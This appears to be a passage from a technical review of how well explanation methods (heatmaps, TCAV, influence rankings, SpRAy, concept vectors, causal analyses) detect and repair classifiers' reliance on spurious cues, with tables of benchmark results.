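The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when a network ignored it as when a network used it. For dogs, the gradient heatmaps highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. An auditor who sees a bright tag therefore learns little about whether the network uses it. None of the four methods gave a reliable sign that the network used the blur.

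Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it explicitly. It did not report the cues in normal networks. This result may depend on the researchers being able to add the tag to any image, so that the example images need not have differed in other ways. In ordinary data, concepts occur together, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how easily a concept vector then picks up the wrong feature.

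The last type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. The influence of training image i on test image t is

−∇ℓ(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i),

where ℓ is the loss on an image, ∇ lists how it changes with each of the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on t would change if training gave image i more weight. The calculation is too slow and unstable for a large network, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model trained to imitate the network.

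Given a test image with a cue, the method ranked more training images with the same cue at the top if the network relied on that cue. This worked for all three cues, including the blur. However, such rankings are often judged by the share of top images that belong to the test image's own class. That share also rises when a network relies on the tag, since all the tagged training images come from one class. An auditor who used this measure would have more confidence in the faulty network.

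### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of faulty and normal networks on images without any cue, to imitate an auditor who has never thought of the tag. With TCAV, they tested only clinical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand. They found no significant difference between the networks, so the auditor would have had no warning.

The heatmap results are less clear than the paper suggests. The two networks' heatmaps did look different, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. But an auditor usually has no second network to compare with, and the heatmaps of two normal networks can also differ by chance. The condition is also stricter than most audits, because a test set from the same hospitals would contain the tag.

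A study with 200 people gives more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew there might be a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
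| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier. Among the others, heatmaps and TCAV lowered its median rating by one point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop anyone from using it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon argued that some explanations of this kind may be effective for unknown correlations after all. Later searches also don't require the auditor to name the cue in advance. The audio pipeline, for example, identified the planted sound for three of the four classifiers that had learned it. But it needed inputs that contained the cue, as did the ranking of training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which looks for the influential parts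 of training images, likewise tests its method on ships that already have the square.

### Benchmarks of concept effects

Planted shortcuts show whether a detector finds a concept. To test whether it measures the concept's effect correctly, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ in that concept. *CEBaB* (2022) was the starting point for text, using restaurant reviews that people rewrote one aspect at a time. On this benchmark, many popular explanation methods did no better than comparing reviews with similar concepts. But the reviews are short, the four aspects have simple relationships, and a rewrite only approximates what the diner would have written after a different meal.

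Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate both texts in each pair from a causal model:

1. They draw a graph of at least eight concepts and write an equation for each, which sets its value from its causes and some random noise.
2. They draw a value for every concept, and choose a persona (some facts about the writer) and a template (an outline based on real texts or interview questions).
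3. The language model GPT-4o writes the text. It runs without randomness, so the same instructions should always produce the same text.
4. For the counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

The correct answer for a pair is the classifier's prediction on the new text minus its prediction on the original. In the three datasets, a model predicts violence at work from interviews with nurses, predicts a disease from patients' posts, and rates the quality of job applicants' personal statements. The answers are exact only for this artificial process. Changing one word in the instructions can also make GPT-4o change unrelated wording, and the classifier's response to that wording counts as part of the concept's effect.

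Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. Five of the methods use matching. To estimate the effect of more education, for example, they find a similar applicant with more education and take the difference between the two predictions. These five differ in how they measure similarity. A sixth method uses a language model to rewrite the text, and a seventh, LEACE, erases the concept from the activations. The eighth, ConceptSHAP, divides credit among concept vectors and produces only an overall ranking, so it is not in the table.

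The error in the table averages three distances from the correct effect, so 0 is perfect. The order score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly ranks the effects of two changes, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, text model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the probabilities of each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
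| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, general language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing with LEACE (diseases only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method gets the order wrong about a quarter of the time, and its advantage depends on the model. The error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a language model trained on the same data, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on it.

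The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best matching method and rewriting both left race out of the top three in their overall rankings, a mistake that would matter in an audit. The matching method listed age instead, and rewriting listed socioeconomic status.

On CEBaB, rewriting had done better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that the results differ because language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, whereas LIBERTy scores methods on their agreement with the causal model. The two benchmarks also measure different things. In LIBERTy's graph for job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Changing the gender therefore changes those concepts too, and even a classifier that ignored gender itself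 would show an effect. A method that scores poorly on LIBERTy may therefore still be useful for an audit of whether a classifier relies on gender itself.

The same pairs show how sensitive the models are to each concept. Each score below is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the classes. The last row gives the effect on the label in the causal model.

| Model | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Applicants: age |
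|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1, not trained | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, not trained | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Effect on the label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to race, gender and age, probably because their developers trained them to. That fits most of the figures, but GPT-4o was more sensitive to the nurses' race than any of the other four models, and more than the causal model warranted. The lower scores could also have a simpler cause. Llama and GPT-4o had no examples of the invented data to learn from, so they had no basis for predicting strong effects.

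### Detection and repair with few exceptions to learn from

A hospital may have fewer examples than the benchmarks above. Delzer and Bender tested methods from several separate literatures on the same small, heavily biased datasets. Most of these datasets had 800 training images, and the irrelevant concept matched the class in 98 per cent of them. Each rare combination of concept and class had eight training images and two validation images. Most datasets also had a second version, with the correlation in only one of the two classes.

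The networks learned the shortcuts. The clearest case was a set of artificial squares, where the network had to judge the brightness of the square but could use the brightness of the background instead. It classified 97.5 per cent of the validation images correctly, but only 1.8 per cent of the test images in its worst group.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which clusters similar heatmaps, to find the groups without knowing the concept. It produced usable labels for both classes in five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect on the squares. SpRAy did worse on faces with a watermark whose boldness indicated whether the person was smiling. It put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them had one, and it missed four other unsmiling faces that did. It found no usable groups when the irrelevant concept was gender and the task was to recognise blond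 hair.

Delzer and Bender got even these results only by drawing the clusters by hand on many different plots, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They already knew the answer, and they doubt that someone who did not know what to look for could have done the same.

Some of the groupings counted as SpRAy's mistakes may reflect real shortcuts that nobody planted. In tissue images from two hospitals, it grouped together images with a black bar across them instead of those with the same colour cast. All the images with a bar came from one class, so the bar could be a shortcut. It grouped the images of blond and dark-haired faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the networks used them, so their count of false alarms may be too high.

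The study also compared five ways to repair the networks. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC removes a concept vector from the activations, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The figures are averages of the four group accuracies, in per cent. They cover the versions with the correlation in both classes and the images of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was size.

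| Data | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert, whom an auditor would have to provide. The other four methods received the true group labels. When SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7 to 57.0 on the smiling faces and rose from 79.6 to 86.8 on the squares, where the two sets of labels were nearly the same. The rise on the squares must be mostly noise, as one would expect with two validation images per rare group.

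### Convincing concepts that do not explain the output

Another test for methods that discover concepts by themselves is whether their explanations match what the network computes. Each explanation consists of concept vectors and a weight for each vector. If it is faithful, one should be able to recover the network's outputs from it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, first checked whether existing measures of faithfulness work. They took a perfect explanation, copied from the network's own last layer, replaced its weights with random numbers, and then replaced the vectors too.

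One established measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random weights, because the measure never uses the weights. Another reproduced the original network's chosen class for 9 per cent of images when given the perfect explanation and for 98 per cent when given the fully random one. This second measure trains an additional network to turn concepts back into activations, so its score partly reflects how that network behaves.

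Kumar and Ahuja's own measure multiplies and adds, with nothing to train:

output for class i = Σₖ (weight of concept k for class i) · (amount of concept k in the image).

They applied it to seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. The last column shows the share of the total probability, from 0 to 1, that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes.

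| Method | Same top class as the network | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| Random vectors and weights | 1.3% | 0.88 |

On the measure in the last column, three published methods are no better than random vectors. This comparison is slightly unfair to CRAFT, which usually gets the top class right and may only have its outputs on the wrong scale. But scale can't fully explain its poor result, because its ranking of all the classes was also almost unrelated to the network's. Getting the top class right isn't a reliable guide either, since the perfect vectors with random weights did so 97.5 per cent of the time.

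The test covered only the last layer and did not include planted shortcuts. A method may leave out a concept that matters if it fails the test, and its vectors may be misnamed even if it passes.

### What recorded data cannot settle

Better methods would reduce many of these errors, but some questions cannot be answered from the data. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) consider questions such as "would the model still classify this person as attractive if they had not smiled?" when the auditor has only observational data, meaning images, concepts and predictions that nobody has intervened on. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that produce the same data also give the same answer.

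Models that predict directly from an image never meet this condition, whatever the question and however the concepts are related. For example, suppose the X-ray machine at the city hospital leaves a faint grain on every film, so the grain and the metal marker always occur together. One classifier responds to the marker and another to the grain, and they make the same prediction for every film on record. Removing the marker from a city hospital film would lower the first classifier's score but not change the second's. More films from the same hospitals would not reveal this difference, because the grain and the marker would still occur together.

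Models that predict only from recorded concepts can fail as well. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so if a model uses both concepts, the answer depends on whether this person's cheekbones would have been high without the smile. Hwang and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the same data and put the chance of an "attractive" prediction at 0.2 and 0.5. They prove that a question is answerable for all models that use a set of concepts T if and only if

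T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W),

where W is the set of concepts that the question changes and ND(W) contains the concepts that W does not influence. For the question about smiling, a model may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. The auditor needs to know what smiling influences, but does not need the rest of the causal graph.

When the condition holds, the answer is

P(Ŷ after W = w | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w, the rest of t) · P(t | x).

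The last factor is the probability that image x shows the combination of concepts t. Suppose a model scores films as 0.05 + 0.50 · O + 0.40 · M, where O is 1 if the film shows opacity and M is 1 if it has a marker. A film that has a marker and shows opacity with probability 0.8 has an expected score of 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.85. Without the marker, its expected score would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45. The probability of opacity stays at 0.8 because a marker does not influence opacity.

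Under this condition, the more questions a model must be able to answer, the fewer concepts it can use and the less accurate it usually is. In a test with coloured digits under a bar, where the digit influenced the bar, the most accurate model used all three concepts, but the estimated effects of changing the digit were far from the truth. Leaving out the bar corrected the estimates but made the model somewhat less accurate. An auditor can sometimes avoid this trade-off by asking a narrower question. For example, a model that uses both the smile and the cheekbones can be used to answer a question about setting both.

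An auditor who can query the classifiers is in a much better position. Erasing the marker from a single film and running both classifiers again would show which one uses the marker and which uses the grain. The auditor still has to judge whether the edited film matches how the film would have looked if the change were real. There is little doubt about this when the edit removes a metal marker, because that changes little else. But to estimate how a film would score if the patient were 20 years older, someone has to decide how ageing would have changed the lungs, and querying the classifier cannot check that decision.

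Sani and colleagues draw conclusions about black boxes from recorded data, but their graphs show only whether a concept influences predictions, not how the prediction for a particular film would have changed if the concept had been different. Their assumptions also rule out concepts that always occur together, such as the marker and the grain.

### The methods compared

The figures in this table come from different tests, so they are not a ranking. "Queries" means the auditor can run the model on inputs of their choice.

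| Method | Access needed | Must someone name the concept? | Evidence on misses | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Predictions and labels | Yes | Misses reliance that leaves every group equally accurate | Low accuracy in a group can have other causes |
| Editing the input | Queries | Yes | Edits of real images sometimes found only a tenth of the effect | Edits can change other concepts; Hide and Seek's scores tracked a planted shortcut well |
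| Matching similar inputs | Predictions and a set of similar inputs | Yes | Missed race among GPT-4o's top three concepts | Listed age in its place |
| Causal graph of predictions | Predictions and recorded concepts | Yes, one column each | Small samples hide arrows | Missing columns can mislead; no error rates for real classifiers |
| Probes | Activations | Yes | Can miss concepts that the network uses | Frequent when concepts are correlated |
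| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Yes | Adebayo and colleagues: found tag and stripes, missed blur | None for planted cues, but likely when concepts are correlated |
| ICON | Activations | Yes | Cannot identify unrecorded concepts | Far fewer than probes in its simulation |
| Heatmaps | Usually the network's internals | No, but a person must recognise the cue | Unreliable for blur | Highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it |
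| Ranking training images | Training data and internals | No, but the input must contain the cue | Found all three planted cues in such inputs | A common quality measure rates the faulty network higher |
| SpRAy | Internals | No, a person names the groups | Delzer and Bender: usable groups in five of nine datasets | 24 of 30 images in one group |
| UNMASK | Queries and training texts | No | Ravuru and Srivastava screen on training texts, where memorised exceptions could hide a shortcut | Confirmed none of 13 sentiment patterns used as controls |
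| Audio pipeline | Queries | No | Named three of four learned shortcuts | None among the planned sounds, but some unexplained concepts |
| Discovered concept vectors | Activations and last layer | No | Kumar and Ahuja: none of seven methods reproduced the outputs closely | Not tested with planted shortcuts |
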